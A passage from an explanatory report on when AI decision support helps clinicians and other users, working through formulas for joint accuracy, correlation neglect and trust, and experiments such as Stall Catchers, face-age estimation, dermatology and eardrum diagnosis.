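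This puts numbers on claim (c), that the more expert the user, the better the AI must be. If *c*/*w* is again 2 for everybody, support helps the junior doctor when the AI is right more than 52% of the time, but it helps the specialist only when the AI is right more than 79% of the time. However, *c*/*w* may differ between users. If the junior doctor can't tell good advice from bad, her *c*/*w* is 1 and she needs an AI that is more accurate than she is, so above 68%. A specialist who is five times as likely to follow good advice as bad needs an AI that is right only more than 59% of the time. Claim (c) therefore holds among users who are equally good at judging advice, but it can reverse if experts are much better at it, and the arithmetic can't show whether they are.

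### The best case for equal accuracy

Claim (b), that an AI should go to users who are about as accurate as it is, is strongest when the goal is complementarity. A user who judged advice perfectly would follow the AI whenever it is right (*c* = 1) and never when it is wrong (*w* = 0), so the pair would fail only when both are wrong. The pair's gain over its more accurate member would be *h*(1 − *a*) if that member is the AI and *a*(1 − *h*) if it is the user. With *a* fixed at 75%, the possible gain is 13 points for the student, 17 for the junior doctor and 9 for the specialist. It peaks at just under 19 points for a user who is also right 75% of the time. For any AI, the possible gain is largest when *h* = *a*.

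A partner can add something only where the better party fails. If either the user or the AI is far more accurate, the other can correct few of the remaining mistakes. The potential gain is largest when the two are equally accurate, but it also depends on how accurate they are. Two partners who are both right 95% of the time can gain at most 4.75 percentage points.

All of this vanishes if the user can't tell good advice from bad. Put *c* = *w* = *s* into the formula and it shrinks to

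*J* = *h* + *s*(*a* − *h*),

which is a weighted average of the two accuracies and so can't exceed the higher one. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, make the same point about a pair who settle disagreements by tossing a coin, and who end up exactly halfway between their two accuracies. When *h* = *a*, the average is just *h*, whatever *s* is. Equal accuracy is where a discerning user has the most to gain from the AI and an undiscerning user gains nothing at all.

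The student, by contrast, would go from 51% to 75% by copying the model every time. This isn't complementarity, because the model alone also scores 75%, but the 24-point gain would still be useful to a clinic that must leave the decision to a person. If the goal is to improve on the user's unaided accuracy by as much as possible, the weakest users have the most to gain, and claim (b) loses its support.

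The two thresholds can also be combined. Let *R* be the user's odds divided by the AI's. The pair achieves complementarity when

(1 − *c*)/(1 − *w*) < *R* < *c*/*w*.

Equal accuracy means *R* = 1, which lies inside this range whenever *c* is larger than *w*. How far the user's accuracy can differ from the AI's depends on how well she judges advice. With the table's values of 80% for *c* and 40% for *w*, an AI with 75% accuracy can form a complementary pair with anyone whose accuracy is between 50% and 86%. With the average rates that Berger and colleagues measured across ten datasets, 34% and 20%, the range is 71% to 84%, and none of the clinic's three groups falls inside it. Claim (b) is therefore a reasonable rule for people who are only slightly more likely to follow good advice than bad, but it is needlessly strict for people who judge advice well.

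### Conditions that don't need independence

Independence is a strong assumption, and some of the results survive without it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, make no assumption about how often the user and the AI err together or about how the user reaches a final decision. They count how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurs, and define two conditions:

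- *Human correction*: when the final decision sides with the user against the AI, the user is right more often than not.
- *Algorithmic correction*: when the final decision sides with the AI against the user, the AI is right more often than not.

If the user never changes an answer that the AI shares, the pair achieves complementarity exactly when human correction and algorithmic correction both hold. Human correction means that the AI errors the user fixes outnumber the correct AI answers she overrides, so the pair beats the AI. Algorithmic correction is the corresponding condition for beating the user. If the user's mistakes are also independent of the AI's, the two conditions become the two thresholds above.

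The conditions are easy to check in any record that contains the user's first answer, the AI's answer, the final answer and the correct answer. Campagner and colleagues checked seven sets of diagnoses by clinicians and found complementarity in three. Algorithmic correction held in all seven, but human correction failed in the other four, where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

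The knee-scan study's own counts suggest that human correction failed because radiologists stuck to their own answers almost regardless of whether the AI was right, rather than because they accepted its errors. They rejected its advice in 202 of the 223 disagreements where it was wrong, but also in 238 of the 284 where it was right. People who do this end up close to their unaided accuracy, so they can beat the AI only if they start out ahead of it or very nearly level. In all three successful datasets, the clinicians started out ahead, by between one and four points.

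In all three, clinicians sometimes changed an answer that the AI had agreed with. In two of them, they corrected more wrong answers this way than they spoiled right ones. Orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays spoiled 16 and corrected 10, yet their accuracy still rose by nine points, to 88%. Campagner and colleagues extend the theorem to cover such cases. For the AI to help, the surplus of good corrections over bad ones, in each direction, has to be larger than the net damage from changing answers the AI agreed with.

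The same counts can be used to test whether the AI's mistakes are independent of the user's. In the largest dataset, of lesions in the colon, the endoscopists were wrong about 23% of the time and the AI about 27%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in about 6% of cases, but both were wrong in 13%, presumably because some lesions are hard for everyone. Neither can correct the other when both are wrong, so an equally accurate AI helps much less when many of its mistakes coincide with the user's, and not at all when all of them do.

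### When the AI knows what the user knows

A user and an AI can make the same mistakes because they rely on the same evidence. Amin and colleagues, who measure an AI's value by what it adds to the user's own information, begin with a case where the two have entirely separate evidence. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the patients who have it, and each raises a false alarm for 1% of those who don't. If one of them flags a patient, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill, because the disease is so rare that most flags are false. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83.1%.

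Suppose a treatment is risky enough that it is justified only when the patient has at least an even chance of having the disease. Neither the doctor's flag nor the AI's would justify treatment on its own, so each alone has almost no value. The doctor can treat the patient when both flag the disease, which makes the two flags very valuable together. The formula for joint accuracy leaves out this benefit because it assumes that agreement changes nothing.

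The 83.1% depends on the two flags coming from separate evidence. If both flags came from the same blood test, the chance of illness would still be 6.5%, and a doctor who counted the test twice would treat about 14 healthy people for every one who was ill. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

To find out when correlation neglect does more harm than the AI does good, Amin and colleagues turn from yes-or-no questions to estimating a quantity, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. The penalty for a mistake is the square of its size, and every error is normally distributed. They measure the quality of information by its precision, one divided by its variance. τ₀ is the precision of what everybody knows beforehand, τᵤ that of the user's own information, τₐ that of the AI's, and λ is the information overlap.

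A user who combines the information perfectly is never worse off with the AI. She gains less as λ rises, and less as her own precision rises, but she always gains something unless the overlap is complete. A user who neglects the overlap has an expected penalty of

1/*T* + 2λτₐ/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τᵤ + τₐ.

The first part is what the penalty would be if the AI's evidence really were separate. The second is the price of the overlap. Without the AI, her expected penalty is 1/(τ₀ + τᵤ). Comparing the two shows that the AI makes her worse off when

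τₐ < (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τᵤ).

If the user already knows less than half of the AI's information, the right-hand side is negative, and even a very weak AI helps. If the user already knows more than half, a weak AI does harm, because the error from counting the shared information twice outweighs the benefit of the little new information the AI adds.

For example, suppose τ₀ is 1, λ is 0.67, and the AI has a precision of 0.9. A user with a precision of 1 needs an AI with a precision above 0.68, so this one helps her slightly, reducing her expected penalty from 0.500 to 0.488. A more expert user, with a precision of 3, needs an AI with a precision above 1.36, so the same AI raises her expected penalty from 0.250 to 0.254.

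This is claim (c) again, but here it doesn't depend on whether experts judge advice better or worse than novices. Both users make the same mistake, and the expert needs a better AI because she has more to lose by diluting what she knows. The example holds the overlap fixed, but in practice it would probably change with expertise. If the expert has read more of the records that the AI was trained on, her overlap is higher than the novice's and she needs an even better AI. If her expertise lies in things the AI can't observe, such as how a patient moves or talks, her overlap needn't be higher. With an overlap below one half, she could use any AI that is better than nothing. Medical researchers often define experts by years of training, which doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of expertise.

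As the AI improves, the best arrangement changes in a way that depends on the overlap. The table shows the AI precision at which each arrangement has the lowest expected penalty when the user and prior knowledge both have a precision of 1.

| Overlap | User alone | User with AI support | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | Never | Up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| Intermediate (0.67) | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
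| High (0.85) | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

For this user, the intermediate pattern occurs when the overlap is between 0.5 and 0.75. In the high pattern, the clinic should use either the user or the AI alone, whichever is better. The last column exists only because of correlation neglect, since a user who combined the information perfectly would always do at least as well as the AI. If people learned not to count the same information twice, AI support would remain the best arrangement up to a higher level of AI accuracy.

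The thresholds also support claim (b). They imply that if any AI would achieve complementarity with a given user, an AI of exactly the user's precision would. Matching the user's precision hardly matters at low overlap, because a much less precise AI would also achieve complementarity. At intermediate overlap, the AI's precision has to be close to the user's.

### Adding trust

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), by the same six researchers, returns to yes-or-no decisions and adds a second trait, the weight a user gives to the AI's evidence. A weight of 1 means full trust, and a weight of 0.5 means the user counts the AI's evidence at half its strength. The user and the AI each have evidence that can be strong or weak, and the user sees how strong the AI's evidence is. Before either sees any evidence, both answers are equally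 likely.

If a user fully trusts the AI and neglects the overlap between its evidence and hers, the AI harms her when its evidence is worth less than (2λ − 1) times hers. This is the earlier threshold without the prior knowledge. In the clinic, the 75% model's evidence is worth about a third as much as that of a specialist who is right 88% of the time. With the model, her accuracy is about 91% if there is no overlap, 89% if the overlap is one half, and 87% if the overlap is 90%, which is below the 88% she achieves alone. She breaks even at an overlap of about two-thirds.

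Improving a weak AI can make its user less accurate. At an overlap of 90%, the harm to a fully trusting user grows until the AI's evidence is worth about 29% of hers. The harm then shrinks, and disappears when the AI's evidence is worth 80% of hers. A clinic that tested a poor model and saw little harm could therefore lose accuracy by upgrading to a somewhat better one.

Distrust protects a user who double-counts evidence. At half trust, harm begins only above 75% overlap, compared with 50% at full trust. But she also makes poor use of a strong AI, so it sooner reaches the point where it would do better without her. The usual advice to trust an AI exactly as much as its accuracy warrants is therefore wrong for people who double-count evidence from a weak AI.

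Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap in practice from ChatBench, a dataset in which crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then saw an answer from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The workers also gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, an AI can do harm only if the overlap exceeds 86%. As expected, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%.

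These workers were far from the conditions under which the theory predicts harm, and the data rule out the extreme form of correlation neglect, in which people ignore the overlap completely. But the data provide little evidence about specialists. A crowd worker who has forgotten most of school physics has almost no overlap with a language model, while a radiologist and a model that look at the same scan may overlap a great deal. The theory predicts harm mainly for pairs like the radiologist and the model, which ChatBench doesn't contain.

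### When nobody knows how good the AI is

In these theories, users misjudge the overlap but know how good the AI's evidence is. Real users often don't know how good it is. For example, a scientist can easily ask a language model to predict the results of 100 experiments and compare its predictions with her own, but she has to run the experiments to learn how often it is right.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a user who knows how reliable she is and how closely the AI's predictions resemble hers, but knows only the minimum reliability of the AI. They ask when she can be certain of doing better with the AI than without it. If she knew the AI's reliability exactly, any new information in its predictions would be enough. When she knows only the minimum, she also needs the AI's errors to be unrelated to hers or, better, to run in the opposite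 direction.

If the errors run in the same direction, she can be certain of a gain only when

δ > γ / *n*.

Here δ is the least the AI's predictions can covary with the truth, γ is the most its errors can covary with the user's, and *n* is the share of the variation in her own predictions that is noise. If half of that variation is noise, δ has to be more than twice γ, and if only a tenth is, more than ten times γ. The better she already is, the larger δ has to be relative to γ before she can safely use the AI. So a form of claim (c) holds even for a perfectly rational user, who neither double-counts nor misjudges advice.

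Byun and Wilder compared the errors of people and language models on real forecasting questions and found that they were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. Requiring a guaranteed gain is a demanding standard, and a user who would accept a probable gain could often use the AI sooner.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves an even more general result about combining judgments by confidence. Two or more parties each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Each party is calibrated, so the answer is yes in exactly 70% of the cases to which that party gives a probability of 70%. A fixed rule then turns the probabilities into one answer, for example by averaging them or following the most confident party. The theorem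 is that the combined answers can be less accurate than those of even the least accurate party, unless the rule always follows the same party except when another is completely certain.

If the clinic always follows whichever of the doctor and the model is more confident, meaning further from 50%, it can be right less often than either alone, even when both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose three of 12 patients are ill. These three look the same to the doctor as two of the healthy patients, so she gives all five a 60% chance of being ill and correctly rules out the other seven. The three look the same to the model as those seven, so it gives all ten a 30% chance and correctly rules out the other two. The model is more confident about the three ill patients, so the clinic follows it and sends them home. Now add 12 more patients for whom the doctor and the model swap roles. Over all 24, the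 doctor and the model are each right 19 times, but the clinic is right only 18 times.

The theorem shows that each such rule fails in some situation that calibration alone can't rule out, though such rules may not fail usually. It covers only rules that use nothing but the probabilities. A doctor who can examine the patient again has more information, and Campagner and colleagues allow for this by letting the final decision depend on the details of the case. The theorem also doesn't apply to every way of scoring answers. If the penalty is the squared error of a probability, averaging the two parties' probabilities is never worse than relying on the worse party.

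Peng and colleagues draw two practical lessons. The first, which comes from the exception for certainty, is to put one party in charge and let the other overrule it only when a mistake is obvious. The second is to collect data on how the parties' answers, taken together, relate to the truth. In the example, every patient who was given 60% by one party and 30% by the other was ill. A clinic that had noticed this in its past records would have got all 24 right. The manager can't find such a pattern from two accuracy figures, even closely matched ones, so she needs the doctors' and the model's answers for the same patients, along with the true diagnoses.

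## Do experiments show that moderate accuracy suits moderately skilled users?

An experiment can test claim (b), that an AI should go to users who are about as accurate as it is, by giving the same AI to people of differing skill. If the claim is right, those closest to the AI's accuracy should do best with it. The Stall Catchers experiment, the source of the clinic's figures, comes close to this test. Inkpen and colleagues published it in 2022, so it is now an early study, and it used a simulated assistant instead of a trained model.

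### One assistant, three levels of skill

The 58 volunteers already played the game, and each labelled 140 clips in four stages. Half of the clips in every stage showed stalled vessels. In the first stage, players practised alone on 20 clips and saw the correct answer each time. In the second, they labelled 40 clips alone without feedback, which gave their baseline accuracy. In the third, they labelled 40 clips with the assistant, a small robot pointing at "flowing" or "stalled", and were told after each clip whether they had been right. In the fourth, they labelled 40 more clips with the assistant but without feedback.

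The main comparison is between the second and fourth stages. Half of the players saw those two sets of clips in the opposite order, so an easier set couldn't be mistaken for a benefit of the AI. Average accuracy rose from 66% to 73%, but results differed greatly among the three groups.

| | Low performers | Mid performers | High performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 16 | 33 | 9 |
| Alone, 20 practice clips | 53% | 68% | 83% |
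| Alone, 40 baseline clips | 51% | 68% | 88% |
| With the 75% assistant | 67% | 74% | 88% |
| Gain over baseline | 16 points | 6 points | 0 points |
| Compared with the better of player and assistant | −8 points | −1 point | 0 points |

The mid performers were closest to the assistant in accuracy, and they gained less than half as much from its help as the low performers. With that help they were about as accurate as the assistant, so on average they didn't achieve complementarity. Of the 33 mid performers, 20 improved, two stayed the same and 11 got worse. Of the 16 low performers, 15 improved and the other stayed the same. Inkpen and colleagues conclude that advice from an equally accurate AI helps some users and harms others.

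The 11 players who got worse are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because scores on 40 clips vary considerably by chance. A player whose true accuracy is 68% will often score as low as 61% or as high as 75%, and the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 10 points. Even if every mid performer had truly gained six points, about eight of the 33 would have appeared to get worse.

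Luck also affects the comparison between groups. Inkpen and colleagues sorted players by their score on the 40 baseline clips and measured each player's gain from that same score. A player who had an unlucky run landed in the low group and would probably have improved without any AI. This is called regression to the mean, and it also distorts the correlation of −0.59 they found between baseline accuracy and gain. By a rough calculation from the spread of scores, the correlation would be about −0.4 even if the assistant had no effect on anyone.

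The practice clips provide a check because they weren't used to sort the players. The low performers scored 53% on those clips, which makes their gain 14 points instead of 16, so most of it looks real. The high performers scored 83%, so their unchanged score of 88% may hide a gain of about five points. Nine players with 20 practice clips each are too few to establish whether that gain is real, and players received feedback in the practice stage but not in the baseline stage.

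The same uncertainty makes it unclear how well the high performers judged the assistant's advice. Per 100 clips, they agreed with 68 of its 75 correct recommendations and rejected 20 of its 25 wrong ones. They did better than the other groups on both measures, and Inkpen and colleagues infer that skilled players could generally tell when to follow the AI. But a player who is right 88% of the time would agree with about 66 of the correct recommendations and reject 22 of the wrong ones without seeing any of them. If 88% was the high performers' true accuracy without help, the advice corrected two of their answers and spoiled two. If their true accuracy was 83%, it corrected about six and spoiled about one, which would make them excellent judges of advice. Claim (c), that more expert users need a better AI, depends on which figure is right, and we can't determine that from the data.

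The experiment's biggest gap as a test of claim (b) is that the assistant's accuracy was fixed at 75%. The mid performers might have done much better with an assistant that was right 90% of the time. To show that 75% suited them, the researchers would have needed to test other accuracy levels.

### The kind of mistake matters too

Inkpen and colleagues did vary the assistant's balance of missed stalls and false alarms. Mid performers' accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with the version that caught 95% of stalls but raised many false alarms, from 66% to 70% with the balanced version, and from 68% to 72% with the version that tended to miss stalls. Six of the eight mid performers who used the first version finished above the assistant's own 75% accuracy, compared with seven of the 25 who used the other two.

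This may be because players working alone, across the three conditions, recognised about 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. An assistant that rarely misses a stall makes up for this weakness. Its false alarms are all on flowing vessels, which players are better at recognising, so they can often overrule it. Per 100 clips, players followed eight wrong recommendations from this version and 13 from the version that missed stalls. In each condition, players improved significantly only on the type of vessel that the assistant recognised better than they did.

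They managed this without understanding the assistant. Most players thought it made the two kinds of error equally often, whichever version they had. Many said they followed it when they were unsure. Of the mid performers who said this, all four with the version prone to false alarms finished above 75%, while four of the five with the balanced version got worse. Following advice when unsure works well if the AI is accurate on the cases the user is unsure about.

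Earlier research on cockpit alerts suggested the same. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) found that setting the alerts to err towards false alarms instead of misses improved accuracy.

The statistical support for tuning is weak, however. The crucial group had eight people, and it gained six points more than the other mid performers, with a standard error of about four points. The researchers report a significant difference between the three versions among mid performers, but that test compares accuracy averaged over both stages, and the group with the best version was already slightly ahead before it saw any advice. Across all 58 players, the versions did not differ significantly. The explanation makes sense and fits the pattern of errors, but somebody needs to repeat the experiment with more people.

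Tuning also shows that a match based on accuracy may not hold when the share of stalls changes. All three versions were right 75% of the time only because half of the clips showed stalls. In the ordinary game, where players see four flowing vessels for every stalled one, the version prone to false alarms would be right only 63% of the time, and the version that misses stalls 87%. A manager who matched users to AIs by accuracy would therefore assign these two assistants differently depending on whether she measured them on the test clips or in the ordinary game. Their effect on players would also change, since false alarms would become much more common.

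### What happens when the AI gets better or worse

Engineers have studied aids of varying accuracy for decades, mostly alarms that help a person watch for rare events while doing something else. Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled earlier experiments on such aids and found that people did worse with an aid than without one when its accuracy was below about 70%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75% and warns that people may keep depending on an aid that falls below it, even though they would do better to ignore it.

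The break-even point differs between users. The arithmetic in the previous section implies that a user who can't tell good advice from bad breaks even when the AI is as accurate as she is. A model with 65% accuracy would therefore help a student who is right 51% of the time, but one with 80% accuracy would be a risk for a specialist who is right 88% of the time. The 70% figure is an average over the people and tasks in those experiments.

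Measuring accuracy on one task can also miss some of an aid's benefits. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled studies of how people respond to alarms and found that people followed an aid more, and checked it less, as it became more reliable. In Schuler's own experiments, participants who had to detect threats while doing a tracking task accepted some loss of detection accuracy to give tracking more attention. An aid that seems useless when researchers score only detection could still help someone doing two tasks at once.

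A more recent experiment shows that accuracy can matter little. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) randomly assigned 110 people to one of five AIs, which all showed a confidence level with each answer. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence levels distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The fifth was right 55% of the time. Before seeing any advice, the five groups scored between 53% and 57%.

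With the 66% AIs, participants reached between 67% and 78% accuracy, and they did better when the AI's confidence was more informative. With the 55% AI, they also reached 78%, which was 21 points above the 57% they had scored alone, even though this AI was slightly less accurate than they were. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, someone who followed the AI whenever it was right and ignored it whenever it was wrong would have scored about 81%, so participants came close to the best possible result.

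This is the large gain that is possible in theory when partners are equally accurate. But comparing the AIs shows that equal accuracy wasn't enough to produce it. The group that reached 67% scored only about one point higher than its AI would have alone, even though this AI was more accurate than the one that helped people reach 78%. The difference between the groups came mostly from whether people could tell when to follow the advice. With only 21 to 23 people in each group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but an 11-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

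A better AI can even lead to worse decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI's recommendations. Recruiters with the better AI judged applications less accurately than those with the weaker one. According to the abstract posted by the Innovation Growth Lab, recruiters with the weaker AI put in more effort and spent more time on the résumés. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, adds that this group improved with practice, while recruiters with the better AI did not.

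In this experiment, the recruiters' chance of catching the AI's mistakes depended on the AI, whereas the formulas for joint accuracy treat it as a trait of the user. This doesn't support giving moderate AI to moderately skilled people, though. The recruiters changed how hard they worked, so the remedy may be to keep them attentive instead of giving them a worse tool. The comparison is also between two groups of recruiters with AI, so it leaves open whether the better AI working alone would have beaten both.

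### Measuring skill without the luck

Researchers can avoid bias from regression to the mean by measuring skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, did this with 732 people recruited online. Participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. Some participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers used the other half to measure each person's ability, so luck on those photographs couldn't create a false gain.

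The AI was more accurate than the average participant and less accurate than the best, and participants knew this. People with low ability still gained the most. The basic pattern from Stall Catchers therefore held up in a much larger and better-designed test.

Caplin and colleagues also found that people benefited more from the AI when they were well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched how often they were right. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was better by one standard deviation got about 20% more benefit. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most. But low ability and poor calibration tended to go together, so many of the people who most needed the advice were poorly equipped to use it well. The researchers estimate that if everybody had been well calibrated, the AI would have narrowed the gap between strong and weak participants nearly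 twice as much as it did.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern in 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. To avoid regression to the mean, Martin measured each radiologist's skill for a given case from all their other unaided cases. Average accuracy rose only slightly with AI, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Less accurate radiologists tended to gain more, though this link narrowly missed statistical significance before calibration was taken into account. When Martin compared equally well-calibrated radiologists, the link was twice as large, and those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained about 0.7 points more.

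These differences are small. The calibration result weakened when Martin used other standard measures of calibration, and it nearly vanished in one of the three experimental designs when that design was analysed separately. The accuracy result held up better. But both studies used a single AI, so they can show that weaker users gain more from it, but not how the best choice of AI changes with the user.

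A deeper problem with matching on unaided accuracy is that skill with AI may be a separate ability. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a study by Riedl and Weidmann that estimated the AI's ability, each person's ability alone, and each person's ability when working with the AI. The two human abilities were statistically distinct. People who were better at working out what others know and think did better with the AI, although they were no better alone. Two doctors with identical test scores could therefore get quite different value from the same model, and a manager who had tested them only without AI could not tell which doctor would benefit more.

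### The average over 106 experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare such different tasks, they expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations.

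On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The first figure may be too high, because the researchers found signs that studies showing a benefit over people alone were more likely to get published. They found no signs of a similar bias in the second figure.

The averages combine two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both the person and the AI working alone, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The type of participant, which ranged from doctors to crowd workers, made no significant difference. The importance of people's accuracy relative to the AI they worked with is broadly consistent with claim (b).

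One set of experiments in the review, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows the split especially clearly because the AI was 73% accurate in both tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well also know when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but the people classifying birds differed from those judging hotel reviews in two ways. They were more accurate than the AI instead of less accurate, and they were also closer to its accuracy, eight points away instead of 18. Under claim (b), that closeness would explain their better result with the AI.

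The seven sets of clinical diagnoses that Campagner and colleagues analysed help to separate the effect of a small accuracy gap from the effect of the clinicians being ahead. In the three that achieved complementarity, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI. In two of the four that did not, the gap was just as small but the AI was ahead, by four points for knee scans and three for inflammation of the small bowel. If only the size of the gap mattered, these two should have achieved complementarity as well. Seven datasets from different tasks are weak evidence, but the results fit the larger review.

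The comparison itself accounts for part of the split. When the AI performs better than the user, the pair has to beat the AI, which can be far better than the user alone. Users in those experiments improved on their unaided performance by 0.74 standard deviations, a large gain but not enough to beat the AI. When the user performs better, any gain over the user's own performance counts as complementarity. But if people had only averaged the AI's accuracy with their own, the pair could never have beaten the better partner, so the gain of 0.46 must come from people choosing well between the two.

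The theory in the previous section suggests that being more accurate than the AI helps because most people stick with their own answers too often. A user who rarely gives way can still form a complementary pair if she is a bit more accurate than the AI, but the margin is smaller if she is less accurate. At the average rates that Berger and colleagues measured, users can form a complementary pair with a 75% accurate AI if their own accuracy is between 71% and 84%.

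Vaccaro and colleagues grouped experiments by whether the people or the AI performed better. They didn't randomly assign people to be better or worse than the AI, so other differences between the tasks may explain some of the difference in results. Their published averages also don't show whether the benefit is greatest when the two perform equally well. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues got larger gains by having the user and the AI answer separately and a second person settle disagreements, provided that this person wasn't a low performer.

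Later work hasn't overturned the average result. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) still describes AI support as usually helpful and complementarity as rare, but it relies largely on the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence. The experiments in that review end in mid-2023, before most of today's general-purpose models existed. As models improve, they will outperform more users, and in the review such users working with AI did worse on average than the AI alone.

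### Is equal accuracy a good rule?

Claim (b) fails as a rule for deciding who should get an AI if the aim is to improve people's work. The least accurate users generally gained the most from a given AI in Stall Catchers, in the face experiment and, more weakly, among the radiologists. A clinic that withheld its 75% model from the students because they weren't a good enough match would be denying it to the people it would help most.

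The claim is partly right if the aim is complementarity, where the user and the AI together do better than either alone. A user far below the AI will rarely add anything to it, and in the pairs that achieved complementarity, the user and the AI were often fairly close in accuracy. But the evidence favours users who are somewhat better than the AI over users who are level with it, and no experiment has shown a peak at equality. To test for a peak, researchers would have to randomly assign people of known skill to AIs of several different accuracies. The experiments so far have varied either the users or the AI, not both.

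Similar accuracy isn't enough either. The mid performers in Stall Catchers were the best match available, and whether they beat their assistant seemed to depend on which mistakes it made. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a less accurate AI with informative confidence helped people more than a more accurate one without it. The clinic's manager would therefore learn more from a list of the cases her junior doctors get wrong than from their average score of 68%. If the model is right about most of those cases, and the doctors can recognise its mistakes on the rest, it is a good match for them even if it is much more or much less accurate than they are.

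## Among clinicians, who gains most from AI support?

Most participants in those experiments were gamers or people recruited online, whereas the clinic's manager employs doctors. Medicine has the most studies that give novices and experts the same AI, but their results conflict. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Of the 34 studies that looked at expertise, nine found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by a similar amount, six found larger gains for non-experts, and two found larger gains for experts. The rest measured something else, such as trust.

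The nine studies do not prove that everybody benefits equally. In at least two of them, one on chest X-rays and one on diagnosis with a chatbot, AI support brought no average improvement, and groups can show equal gains simply because neither gained anything. Small studies also tend to end up in this category because they can miss a real difference between groups.

The bigger problem is that the studies define "expert" differently. In one study an expert is a subspecialist, and in another it is any doctor who has finished training. Neither definition shows whether the clinicians were better or worse than the AI. The same residents could be less accurate than one AI and more accurate than another, and they would probably gain only from the first.

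The reviewers suggest that expertise mainly affects how readily clinicians accept advice. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker for behaviour than for attitudes. In four of five studies of attitudes, experts trusted the AI less or found it less helpful. Of ten studies that recorded what clinicians did with the advice, five found that experts followed it less often and five found no clear pattern. Whether caution helps experts depends on how accurate they are compared with the AI.

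### Skin lesions, eardrums and autism records

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists in Germany. Each rated 24 pictures of skin lesions on a slider from benign to malignant, then saw the AI's rating and could move the slider again. The researchers made the AI's advice correct on 19 of the 24 pictures and told participants that the AI was about 80% accurate.

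Average accuracy rose from 63% to 65%, although the rise calculated from the raw counts is only one percentage point. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.3% among dermatologists with up to five years' experience, and from 64.1% to 65.2% among those with more experience. The difference between these gains is not statistically significant.

The dermatologists could have gained much more from the AI than this. In 1,384 cases they were wrong and the AI was right, so they would have gained 26 points if they had always known when to follow its advice. They ended up with the right answer in only 139 of those cases, or 10%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they abandoned the right answer in 82 of 569 cases, or 14%. Slider positions near the middle counted as wrong, so some of these changes were small shifts rather than changes of mind. Still, people who take so little advice can't gain much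 from it at any stage of their career.

Another weakness of the comparison by career stage is that splitting the dermatologists at five years did not separate skilled readers from unskilled ones. The two groups were only 0.6 points apart without AI, so comparing them could not show whether skilled readers gain less.

Doctors and students in Sweden made far more use of advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 pictures of children's eardrums to 259 of them. Participants had 30 seconds to decide whether each eardrum was normal, was acutely infected or had fluid behind it. They then saw the same pictures again with advice from a made-up AI that was right on 18 of the 21 (86%).

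| | Medical students | Up to 5 years | 6–10 years | 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 78 | 74 | 34 |
| Alone, all pictures | 64% | 61% | 64% | 69% |
| With AI, all pictures | 74% | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Alone, 3 pictures with wrong advice | 35% | 40% | 42% | 56% |
| With AI, 3 pictures with wrong advice | 17% | 24% | 27% | 36% |

Every group gained between 10 and 12 points with AI support. The most experienced doctors had the highest scores with AI because they had started with the highest scores, but even they did worse than the AI alone. No group repeated the test without AI, so some of the gain may come from seeing the pictures a second time.

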